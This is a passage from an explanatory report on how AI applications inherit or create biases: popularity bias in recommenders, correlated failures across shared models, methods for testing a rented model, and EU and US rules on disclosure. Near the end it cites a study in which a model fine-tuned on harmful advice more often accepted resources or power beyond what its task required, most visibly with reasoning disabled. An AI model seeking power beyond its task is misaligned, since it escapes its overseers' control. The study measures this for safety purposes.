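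A positive value means the system recommends the group more than users' past choices justify. For groups based on popularity, the average size of this gap in the top MovieLens recommendation was 10.4 percentage points with LLaMA and 2.4 with SASRec. LLaMA recommended the most popular films too often. In the top 20 recommendations, though, its gap was 1.3 points, smaller than SASRec's 2.8. The researchers attribute LLaMA's smaller gap to the builder's software, which takes the title LLaMA writes and finds the real items closest to it. On Steam, LLaMA did worse than SASRec at every list length.

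LLaMA also favoured certain genres, such as crime, and Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to associations from pretraining. It could still recommend a comedy after they removed comedies from the fine-tuning data. This shows that knowledge from pretraining survives fine-tuning, but not necessarily that a preference for comedies does. Another problem is that language models may have seen MovieLens in training. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites an estimate that GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of one version of the data and Llama 3.1 405B about 13%.

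Fine-tuning can also create new favourites. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites several studies in which fine-tuning on recommendation data increased popularity bias. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?*, found that fine-tuning can make a model rely less on the user's history. Before fine-tuning on Amazon purchase data, the instruction in the prompt and the user's history had about equal influence on the model's predictions. Afterwards, the instruction had 4.7 times as much influence as the history for toys and 6.6 times as much for clothing.

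Wang and colleagues then hid the user's history and ranked all the items by how likely the model was to recommend them. Nearly 80% of its top recommendations for real users came from the highest-ranked fifth of these items, compared with only about 20% of the items users actually chose. They trace the problem to the training examples, which all contain the same instruction but different histories, so the model learns to rely on the instruction. The bias grew as fine-tuning went on, which supports their explanation. A builder who found such favourites in a fine-tuned recommender might wrongly blame the underlying foundation model.

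Some builders keep a conventional recommender and use a language model only to turn item descriptions into vectors. For these systems, *BiFair* (2025) distinguishes unfairness already present in the vectors from unfairness that arises when the recommender trains on them. Correcting only one would leave the other in place.

Song and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that further training can remove an existing preference. They used DPO, a form of preference training, on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and 5,000 pairs of products. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally suitable. After training in which Amazon had the better product in exactly half of the pairs, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time. The reward models built on Llama and Gemma needed far more pairs before their values came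 close together, but nobody had chosen those pairs to target the difference, and Amazon's advantage was small to begin with.

When Amazon had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models' preference for it rose to between 78% and 83%, again with equally suitable products. Every training example correctly identified the better product, so checking the examples for errors would not have revealed the problem. After similar training with invented shops, the models chose the favoured shop 70% to 75% of the time. Real purchase records are unlikely to be balanced between shops, since some sell better products than others. Fine-tuning on these records could therefore strengthen a preference the backbone already had, or create a new one.

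## Do applications built on the same model go wrong together?

Asking a second shopping assistant or opening a second news digest helps catch errors and omissions only if the two applications make different mistakes. If both digests run on a model that tends to drop objections, the second will probably leave out the library petition too, and the reader may take the agreement as confirmation. A fault in a shared model can also affect many products at once. The health app and the journaling app whose developers reported trouble on iOS 27 both relied on Apple's model.

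### How to measure shared failure

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they called algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the term to systems that share only some parts, such as training data or a foundation model. They also introduced a measure of the result, *outcome homogenisation*. It is the rate at which every system fails the same person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently:

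*H* = Pr(all *k* systems fail the same person) / (*f*₁ · *f*₂ · … · *f*ₖ)

Here *f*₁ is the share of people the first system fails, and so on. Suppose three applications each fail 10% of people. If their failures were independent, the share of people failed by all three would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If that share is actually 2%, *H* is 2 / 0.1 = 20.

The highest possible ratio depends on the failure rates. In this example it is 100, which would occur if all three applications failed the same 10% of people. If each application failed half of all people, the ratio could not exceed 4. A ratio of 4 therefore means complete overlap in a market where each application fails half of all people, but only slight overlap where each fails 10%.

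Overlap doesn't change the average number of failures per person, which is 0.3 in the example. If failures were independent, about 27% of people would meet at least one. With complete overlap, only 10% would, but every application would fail them. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) argue that being failed by every application is a distinct harm, because someone rejected by one employer or lender can try another, while someone rejected by all of them loses access to work or credit.

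A high ratio does not prove that a shared component caused the failures. Suppose 22% of people are hard cases, such as speakers with an unusual accent, and each application independently fails 45% of them and nobody else. Each application then fails about 10% of people, all three fail about 2%, and the ratio is again 20, even though the applications share no component.

### Shared data and shared models

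Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of sharing training data by training classifiers on loan records and US census data, for instance to predict whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one condition, all the classifiers learned from the same people's records. In the other, each learned from different people drawn from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but the classifiers with shared data generally failed the same individuals more often. There were exceptions, partly because few people are failed by every classifier, which makes the ratio of observed shared failures to those expected by chance unstable. In the census data, this ratio stayed close to 1 for racial groups, so a check that compared only groups would have missed most of the overlap.

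Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. The researchers built pairs of classifiers for photographs of celebrities, one to detect earrings and one to detect necklaces. Pairs built on the image model CLIP failed on the same photographs less often than pairs trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch picked up quirks of the photo collection, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others from doing so.

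The method of adaptation also mattered. Classifiers trained on the output of an unchanged CLIP had more homogeneous failures than classifiers made by fine-tuning all of CLIP. The same was true of the language model RoBERTa on four text tasks. But fine-tuning that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged made failures about as homogeneous as full fine-tuning did, so the share of weights that two applications have in common is a poor guide to how often they will fail together. None of these experiments compared applications built on one foundation model with applications built on several different ones, which is the comparison a builder would most want.

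Commercial systems do fail together. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an analysis of nine commercial models for text, images and speech, from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. In every market studied, the models all succeeded or all failed on the same item more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one model improved, the gains went mostly to people the other models already served well. The researchers did not know what data or models the companies had used, so they could not say whether shared components caused the models to fail together.

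### One vendor, 156 employers

The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. Pymetrics then trains a classifier, which is not a language model, to pick out people who play like the employer's current staff. Most of the classifiers differ, but they use largely the same games, and pymetrics keeps an applicant's results for 330 days.

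On average, the algorithms declined to recommend 41.8% of applications, which usually meant that no one at the employer considered them. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figure would be about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 4% received no recommendation. For every number of applications, the share of people who received no recommendation exceeded the researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate.

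This shows that one vendor's classifiers rejected the same people more often than chance would predict, but not how much of the excess came from sharing a vendor. The researchers had no independent measure of who was suited to the jobs, and employers that didn't share a vendor might also have turned down many of the same weak candidates. People also tend to stop applying once they find a job, so those with ten applications probably include a disproportionate number whom employers kept rejecting.

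The researchers also analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce, and the researchers suggest that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may be particular to centralised screening. But the employers in the experiment had little reason to agree on whom to reject, because its designers had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ much more.

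In a simulation, the researchers had 495 pymetrics models score 939 applicants. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so none was rejected by all of them. When the simulated applicants applied only to jobs connected to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

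### Does a different supplier make different mistakes?

For language models, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. They used published results from two leaderboards:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
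| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same architecture | 7.6 points | not measured |

The last two rows, which come from a regression that also accounts for accuracy, suggest that a builder gains only a little independence by switching to another company's model. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. A builder looking for a second opinion usually wants another good model, which will tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

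Models from different suppliers can also give the same wrong answers. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

When employers use different models, far fewer applicants are rejected everywhere than when they all use the same one. One study had 20 language models rate real résumés, then simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the employers used one model, they would interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. With fully independent rankings, the figure would have been 0.3%. Restricting employers to one company's models raised the share with no interview only somewhat above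 20%.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Raghavan and Garg (2026), the last of whom also worked on the correlated-errors study, question how much of this agreement is surprising. They reanalysed the same two leaderboards' data with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others and some wrong answers to be more likely than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

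However, the correction can hide real dependence, because the only evidence that a question is hard is that many models get it wrong. If nearly all language models share a mistake, this method will classify the question as difficult. When Jo and colleagues fitted their statistical model to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared almost independent, and the correlation between them emerged only as the researchers added other companies' models. They conclude that they can't tell whether shared habits or hard questions are the right explanation for HELM. The distinction may not matter to a user, since a second application that fails on the same question is no help in either case. It matters to a builder, because changing the model can fix only a shared habit.

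Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared errors than the supplier's name. They measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well pairs of their responses compress together as computer files. Models that wrote less alike shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

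### News, search and writing

Wrong answers to exam questions are easier to count than shared framing or omissions. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results and found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) audited five AI search systems and found that they used different sources and combined them differently. Both studies compared whole products, which had different search indexes and instructions as well as different models, so neither shows whether two products with the same underlying model would omit the same facts. Using different models wouldn't guarantee variety, since many models favour the same sources.

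Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 example replies. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none dealt with the topics tested later. The fine-tuned model still produced some metaphors more than others, such as comparing time to a river. It did not pick up the comparison when the researchers added an example that likened time to a sandwich, and 48% of its metaphors used the river. Adding an example that used the model's most common metaphor made that metaphor much more common.

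Fortier and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that fine-tuning amplifies such habits but does not introduce them. The model learned the unlikely comparison when the training set contained five to seven copies of it. Two writing assistants lightly fine-tuned from the same base model would probably share many of the images that the base model uses most, unless their builders had deliberately trained against those images.

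Claims that different models also write alike need more care. An earlier study asked 25 models for metaphors about time and found that the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the test with newer models on 12 topics and found more than two clusters for every topic. It attributes much of the measured similarity to the models all answering the same prompt. Similar style also need not mean similar ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that coding assistants appeared to standardise the style of people's code in programming contests, while people's approaches to the problem remained diverse.

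### The case for sharing a good model

If one backbone is much more accurate than its rivals, making some applications use a worse one creates extra errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) works out when sharing is still best. Let *r*₁ be the error of the better model and *r*₂ that of the alternative. A share ρ of each model's error is common to all its users, and λ is the weight that society gives to errors that add up across users, relative to each user's own error. With many users, everyone should use the better model if

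*r*₂ − *r*₁ ≥ 2λ(ρ*r*₁ − σ),

where σ is the covariance between the two models' common errors. Suppose *r*₁ is 10, *r*₂ is 12 and ρ is 0.5. If the models' common errors are unrelated (σ = 0), sharing is best as long as λ is no more than 0.2. If σ is 3, the limit rises to 0.5. The high agreement between language models therefore strengthens the case for sharing, because switching some users to a worse model that makes the same mistakes achieves little.

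*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics have exaggerated the danger of exclusion in hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, replacing a shared algorithm with many different ones may change who is unemployed, but not how many people are. When two employers rank candidates identically, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up.

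This argument doesn't carry over to summaries and search answers. When one applicant doesn't get a job, someone else does, but when every digest leaves out the petition, no other reader learns about it instead. Markets can also correct a consensus because prices respond to choices, whereas nothing similar happens when every digest leaves out a fact. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) had language models choose carriers in a simulated freight market. The models agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on how the market was organised, since prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices.

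Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that two employers can each do better by adopting the same, more accurate hiring algorithm, yet together hire weaker candidates than if both had kept their own less accurate but independent judgements. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a single algorithm could pool all the independent judgements. In their simulations, this pooled algorithm chose the best candidates, separate algorithms did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They acknowledge that pooling may be too expensive in practice. It also requires independent judgements, and research on correlated errors suggests that today's language models provide fewer of these than there are models.

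The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that sharing information can hinder learning over time. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each picking whichever had done better so far. When everyone shared one record of results, early bad luck could lead them all to abandon the better option permanently. When groups kept separate records, at least one group was more likely to keep trying the better option, and society identified it more often. A recommender could similarly stop suggesting a new shop or small newspaper after a few poor early results, and if every application relied on that recommender, the shop or newspaper would have few chances to show that the judgment was wrong.

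## How can a builder tell an inherited distortion from one of their own making?

To find the cause of a distortion, a builder has to change one component of the application at a time and measure the difference. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it works with a rented model. Reading the application's output alone isn't enough, because different faults can produce the same result. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, compare the components of an AI product to the ingredients of a blended soup, which are hard to separate once mixed.

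### Tests for a rented model

Suppose the builder of the news digest suspects that it drops objections to the closure of libraries, schools and clinics.

1. Collect several hundred real articles about closures and use the same ones in every test.
2. Choose one distortion and define it so that two people would usually agree on whether a summary has it. "The summary mentions no objection to the closure" works better than "the summary is biased".
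3. Save the exact text that the application sends to the model. If the objection isn't in that text, the model couldn't have included it, and the cause is the article or the builder's software.
4. Run the model alone, with each complete article and a plain request for a two-sentence summary. Then run the full application on the same articles.
5. Replace the backbone and keep everything else the same. Then restore the original backbone and replace the documents.
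6. Change a single feature of each article, such as the outlet's name, the party that runs the council or the ethnicity of a campaigner, and leave every other word as it was.

Suppose the model alone leaves out objections in 58% of summaries, and the full application leaves them out in 70%. The builder's prompt and software then account for the extra 12 points. Removing the application's 400-word limit and system prompt, one at a time, would show how much each contributes.

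A builder tests the model alone by removing their own additions but keeping the article. The political tests of RAG systems showed that models behave very differently without a document, so a score based on the model's answers from memory would be a poor guide to how it writes the digest. A model accessed through a provider also comes with any filters or instructions that the provider adds. If the weights are public, the builder can repeat the test through another host, as researchers did when they traced Kimi K2.6's refusals to its developer's own service.

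Replacing the backbone is also an imperfect test. The builder probably developed the prompt on the original model, and another model may handle it badly for reasons unrelated to its usual habits. Rerunning both models with a plainer prompt helps to check this. In the tests of review summaries, most of the gap between Phi-3 and a small Llama model disappeared when the instruction changed.

Changing one feature is more precise, because the rest of the article stays the same. AI Forensics did this with characters' ethnicity, and researchers did it with the names of shops and news outlets. But the test detects only distortions that depend on the chosen feature. If the digest drops objections equally often whichever party runs the council, changing the party won't reveal the habit. The model may also have learned which party really runs a well-known council, so the builder should give the council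 an invented name in every version. In a RAG application, the change can affect the search as well as the answer. Running the test once with the search on and once with fixed documents separates these effects.

### Separating the model from the documents

If a builder replaces the backbone and the documents only separately, the new backbone is never tested with the new documents. Testing all four combinations of old and new also shows whether the effect of changing one depends on the other.

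In this invented example, the builder has two articles about each closure, the one the digest normally uses and a fuller report that an editor picked because it mentions an objection near the top. The table shows the share of summaries that mention no objection.

| | Usual articles | Fuller articles | Reduction from fuller articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backbone A | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
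| Backbone B | 52% | 20% | 32 points |
| Reduction from replacing A with B | 18 points | 30 points | |

The *model effect* is the average of 18 and 30, or 24 points. The *document effect* is the average of 20 and 32, or 26 points. The *interaction* is the difference between 30 and 18, so replacing the model helps 12 points more when the articles are fuller.

The interaction arises even though neither model's habit changes. In 40% of the usual articles, the text that reaches the model contains no objection, so neither model can include one. When the text does contain an objection, A omits it 50% of the time and B 20% of the time, whichever set the article comes from. With the usual articles, the total omission rate is therefore 40% + (60% × 50%) = 70% for A and 40% + (60% × 20%) = 52% for B. The poor sources reduce the difference between the models from 30 percentage points to 18.

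A builder who replaced only the backbone would cut the omission rate by 18 points and might decide that B wasn't worth a higher price. With better sources, the same replacement would cut the rate by 30 points. Testing only the documents would be just as misleading, because fuller articles cut the rate by 20 points with A and 32 with B. Making both changes lowers it from 70% to 20%, a 50-point drop that is larger than the two separate reductions combined.

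### How many summaries are enough?

Small differences between models can easily be chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, points out that two runs of the same model can give scores further apart than the published scores of two rival models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of inputs a comparison needs. With one output per input from each model, it becomes

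*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (*V*_A + *V*_B − 2*C*) / δ².

Here δ is the difference the builder wants to detect, *V*_A and *V*_B are the variances of the two models' scores, and *C* is the covariance between those scores. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

If a summary scores 1 for leaving out the objection and 0 for including it, the variance is about 0.25 when roughly half the summaries leave it out. *C* is zero when the two models summarise different articles, so detecting a 5-percentage-point difference takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 summaries from each model.

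Giving both models the same articles reduces this number, because some articles make any model more likely to drop the objection. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, *C* is 0.125 and the builder needs about 785 summaries from each model, using 785 articles in total instead of 3,140.

McNemar's test is the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends it for comparing classifiers. It uses only the inputs on which the two models differ. With a correlation of 0.5, the models would differ on about a quarter of the 785 articles, or 196. A 5-point gap would mean A alone dropped the objection in about 118 of these and B alone in about 78. If the models differed on only a tenth of the articles, just over 300 would be enough to detect the same gap.

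The interaction takes more data to measure because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting an interaction of 5 points needs roughly twice as many articles as detecting a 5-point gap between two models. A builder with 785 articles could measure the 12-point interaction in the example fairly comfortably, but not one of 3 or 4 points.

If articles are scarce, the builder can generate several summaries of each. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Spreading the same 1,980 answers over 1,980 different questions would help more, lowering the detectable difference to about 4.2 points by the same formula.

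Related articles provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If 50 of the articles report the same library closure, a model that drops one objection will probably drop it in most of them. Miller found that accounting for such clusters tripled the margin of error on one reading test, where many questions concerned the same passage. Offsetting that increase would take nine times as much data.

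A builder should test at the temperature the application uses. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise, since the model then nearly always gives the same answer, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test. Suppose a model's chance of leaving out the objection varies evenly across articles, from one in three to certainty. At normal temperature, it omits the objection 67% of the time on average. At zero, it always omits the objection for articles where that chance was above one half and always includes it for the others, so the rate rises to 75%.

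Before comparing two models, the builder should compare one model with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a *null test*. Each of 40 versions of two small open models answered the same 180 questions twice. A version's two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed. In two of the 40 cases the difference was statistically significant, as a 5% false-alarm rate would predict. At that rate, a builder who changes 20 features of an article one at a time should expect about one false alarm. The builder should therefore repeat any surprising result on new articles.

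### Habits that every model shares

Replacing model A with model B can't reveal a habit that both have. Research on correlated errors suggests that shared habits are common, even among models from different suppliers. To detect one, the builder needs to compare the summaries with something that doesn't come from a model.

The source text is the easiest reference to use. For each article, an editor can mark the official reason for the closure, the main objection and any expression of doubt, such as "an early staff estimate". The builder then counts how often each appears in the summary. If official reasons appear 90% of the time and objections 50%, the summaries are lopsided, whatever other models do. Comparing summaries with their sources works well for finding omissions, invented details and lost hedges. It works less well for emphasis, because the article may open with the official reason,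 and a faithful summary would do the same.

Summaries written by people show how much of the imbalance comes from the two-sentence limit. If experienced editors drop the objection from a quarter of their summaries under the same limit, and a model drops it from half, the extra omissions come from the model. But one newsroom's summaries also reflect that newsroom's habits, as the BBC summaries did in the tests of framing.

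For framing, the builder may have to ask experts to label the summaries directly, and the experts should not know which model wrote each one. They will disagree about many cases, as the annotators of political news did even over single statements. The builder can reduce the disagreement by asking narrower questions, such as whether the first sentence gives the council's reason or the objection.

### When another model does the judging

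Reading 1,570 summaries takes days, so most builders will have another model do it. That model may share the bias it is supposed to measure. If it also treats the council's reason as the natural opening, it will label slanted summaries as neutral, and both backbones will appear unslanted.

Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be perfect to detect a change. If its mistakes are the same before and after, they cancel out, unless the change is entirely of a kind the judge can't detect. This is a good argument for testing one model before and after an update. It is weaker for comparing two suppliers' models, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's writing than on the other's, as the all-GPT jury in the framing tests may have done.

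Even if a judge model makes the same mistakes on two models, those mistakes can shrink the measured difference between them. Kaplan used a Llama model to label medical advice as harmful or safe. On answers already known to be harmful or safe, it labelled all the correct answers safe but only 77% of the harmful ones harmful. With this judge, a real difference of 10 percentage points between two models' rates of harmful advice would appear as 7.7.

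When the same judge labelled 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. This doesn't show that the labels were accurate, because a biased judge can repeat its mistakes just as reliably. Kaplan also compared the judge's labels with those of two reviewers on 60 replies, and they agreed in 96% of cases where the reply took a clear position. This check was not fully independent, because one reviewer was an AI assistant and the other was Kaplan, who labelled only 20 of the replies.

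A builder can do better with modest effort by having two people label 100 summaries from each backbone, without knowing which backbone wrote each one, and then calculating the judge's error rate for each backbone separately. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, 100 summaries give a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is enough to detect a strong bias towards one model but not a slight one. It is also sensible to use a judge from a different company than either backbone, and to ask it narrow questions about the text instead of whether a summary is fair.

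Asking the backbone about its own habits can't replace any of this. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Mini's stated preference among news sources didn't match its choices. Kaplan points out that a model's description of itself comes from the same weights as the behaviour in doubt. A builder might use such answers to decide which features to test, but can't use them to rule out a habit.

### Testing again after an update

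Each of these results applies to one version of one model. An update can change an application abruptly, as it did when the health app stopped working on a test version of iOS 27, and a smaller change may go unnoticed for months. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

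A builder should keep the test articles and the old outputs, and repeat the test after every announced update. Repeating it at regular intervals also helps, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. If the judge is also a rented model, it may have changed too. Having the current judge label the old outputs again keeps the comparison fair.

When the test finds no significant change, the builder still needs to know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan reports this as an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. Suppose the omission rate on 785 articles rises by 1 point after an update, and the old and new versions differ on a quarter of the articles. The interval runs from about −1.9 to 3.9 points, so the bound is 3.9, and the builder can rule out a change of 5 points but not one of 3.

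A model's settings matter as much as its version. Many current models can reason step by step before they answer, and builders often shorten or disable this reasoning to save time and money. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 examples of medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and then measured how often the model declined offers of more resources or power than its task required. The table shows the percentage-point change in that rate from a version trained only on correct advice.

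| Harmful share of the training data | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from one trained on none when reasoning was on, but the same weights behaved very differently when it was off. The study tested small, deliberately damaged models, not slanted summaries, so its effect sizes won't carry over to a news digest. But a builder who tests with reasoning on and later switches it off to cut costs can't rely on the earlier result.

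An average over many traits can also hide a change. In a preliminary run with seven traits, Kaplan found that two had shifted clearly but the overall score had not moved. After an update, a digest could drop more objections but state fewer guesses as facts, and its overall quality score might not change.

### What providers have to disclose

Providers could save builders some of this work by publishing their own tests for slant, omission and calibration, but Apple, for example, gave no figures for stereotyping when it announced its new models. Even a thorough report would describe the model with the provider's prompts, so builders would still have to test it with their application's own. The report would mainly show them which habits to look for.

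In the European Union, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give builders who integrate them the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The Act's minimum list includes the tasks the model is meant for, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't include the results of bias tests, so a provider can comply without disclosing how often its model leaves out objections.

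According to Record of Record, a site that tracks regulation, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2, 2025, and penalties were postponed until August 2, 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Cooley reports that it entered into force on July 27. The provisional deal behind the regulation kept the timetable for Article 53, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

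One of the amendments to the AI Act makes it easier for builders to test for bias, though it doesn't require them to. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, health or political opinions. Previously, the Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the exception now covers AI models and systems more widely, if the data are strictly necessary and the builder has first considered synthetic or non-sensitive data. Builders can run many tests without sensitive data by using articles with invented names.

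In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and its developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The rule against intentional encoding is hard to apply to a slant that came from the training text without anyone choosing it.

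To apply the order, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, the summary documents known as model, system or data cards, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. If an agency decides it needs them, it may also request the results of bias tests and any system prompts, filters or fine-tuning added by a vendor that didn't develop the model. With both, an agency could begin to separate the model's slant from the vendor's. Vought concedes, however, that a vendor further from the developer will usually have less information to give. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

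Individual agencies have since written their own terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, introduced a contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops most references to unbiased AI principles and asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually and acknowledge uncertainty. The government may run its own automated tests for bias. A contractor must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. To notice such a change, a contractor that rents its model would have to repeat its own tests or rely on the provider to announce it.

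The clause covers chatbots as well as document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature, if those tools process government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors must supply guidance and documentation when compliance depends on how the customer configures the model. The Pentagon followed on October 20 with template contract language for the two principles. Its buyers can adapt that language to the risk of each purchase, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

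None of these rules gives a private builder any rights against a provider. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, suggests copying part of the GSA clause into private contracts because it combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and a right to test it. With notice alone, the digest's builder would know when the backbone will change but not how the change will affect the summaries. Zava acknowledges that a small company may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

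### Errors that grow along the supply chain

Even honest disclosure can mislead by the time it reaches the builder. Hopkins and colleagues studied this with a hiring tool whose developer must explain each decision to the applicant. Other companies' models process the application first, so the developer can't easily examine the whole system. The developer receives an explanation from each supplier and combines these with its own.

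The explanations in the study are *local linear approximations*, which estimate how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. Suppose one company's model raises an experience score by 2 for every extra year of work, and the hiring tool raises an applicant's rating by 3 for every point of experience. Multiplying the two, an extra year raises the rating by 6. But each company only estimates its own figure. If both estimates are 10% too high, the combined explanation is 21% too high, and with three companies it would be 33% too high.

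In practice, the errors vary randomly and some cancel out. Hopkins and colleagues proved a limit on the expected squared error for a chain of *d* models:

error at the end ≤ *C*^(*d*−1) · (error at the start) + *K* · (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2)).

*C* and *K* depend on how strongly the models respond to their inputs and how noisy the explanations are. With *C* = 2 and four models, the first company's error could grow eightfold, and the later companies could add at most 7*K*. The limit on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain when *C* is greater than 1, but early errors fade when *C* is below 1.

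The researchers then simulated chains and branching networks of small neural networks, and compared the combined explanations with ones computed directly from the complete system. The two kinds of explanation pointed in increasingly different directions as the networks became longer or wider. An applicant would also have had to change more to reverse a rejection by following the combined explanation than by following the direct one.

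The simulated networks were tiny, used artificial data and contained no language models, so the results don't show how quickly information about a real backbone becomes less useful. Hopkins and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they extend the lesson to all kinds of information. Still, a builder who tried to estimate the digest's slant from separate reports on its backbone, embedder and reranker would face a similar problem. In the political tests of RAG systems, the model's and embedder's separate scores did not determine the whole system's bias. Querying every supplier's model directly can take hundreds or thousands of requests for a single explanation, but measuring how often the digest drops objections takes only one run of the complete application per test article.

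## What can a builder do about a distortion once it is found?

Suppose the tests show that the model behind the news digest leaves out the objection in half of its summaries, even when the text it receives contains one. The builder's options depend on how much of the system they control. Any builder can edit a prompt or check an output. Replacing the model requires another supplier, fine-tuning requires training data and a provider that allows it, and changing the model's internal activity requires access to its weights.

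### Changing the prompt or the input

Adding an instruction takes almost no effort. In the tests on stereotypes and shops, specific instructions worked better than general ones, though some of the specific ones reversed the habit. For the digest, "If the article reports an objection, include the main one" is therefore more likely to work than "Be balanced."

The instruction can't recover an objection that the builder's software has already cut. Following it also takes up part of a two-sentence summary, so the model may leave something else out. If the summaries now mention the petition but drop the word "estimate", the builder has replaced an omission with an overconfident claim.

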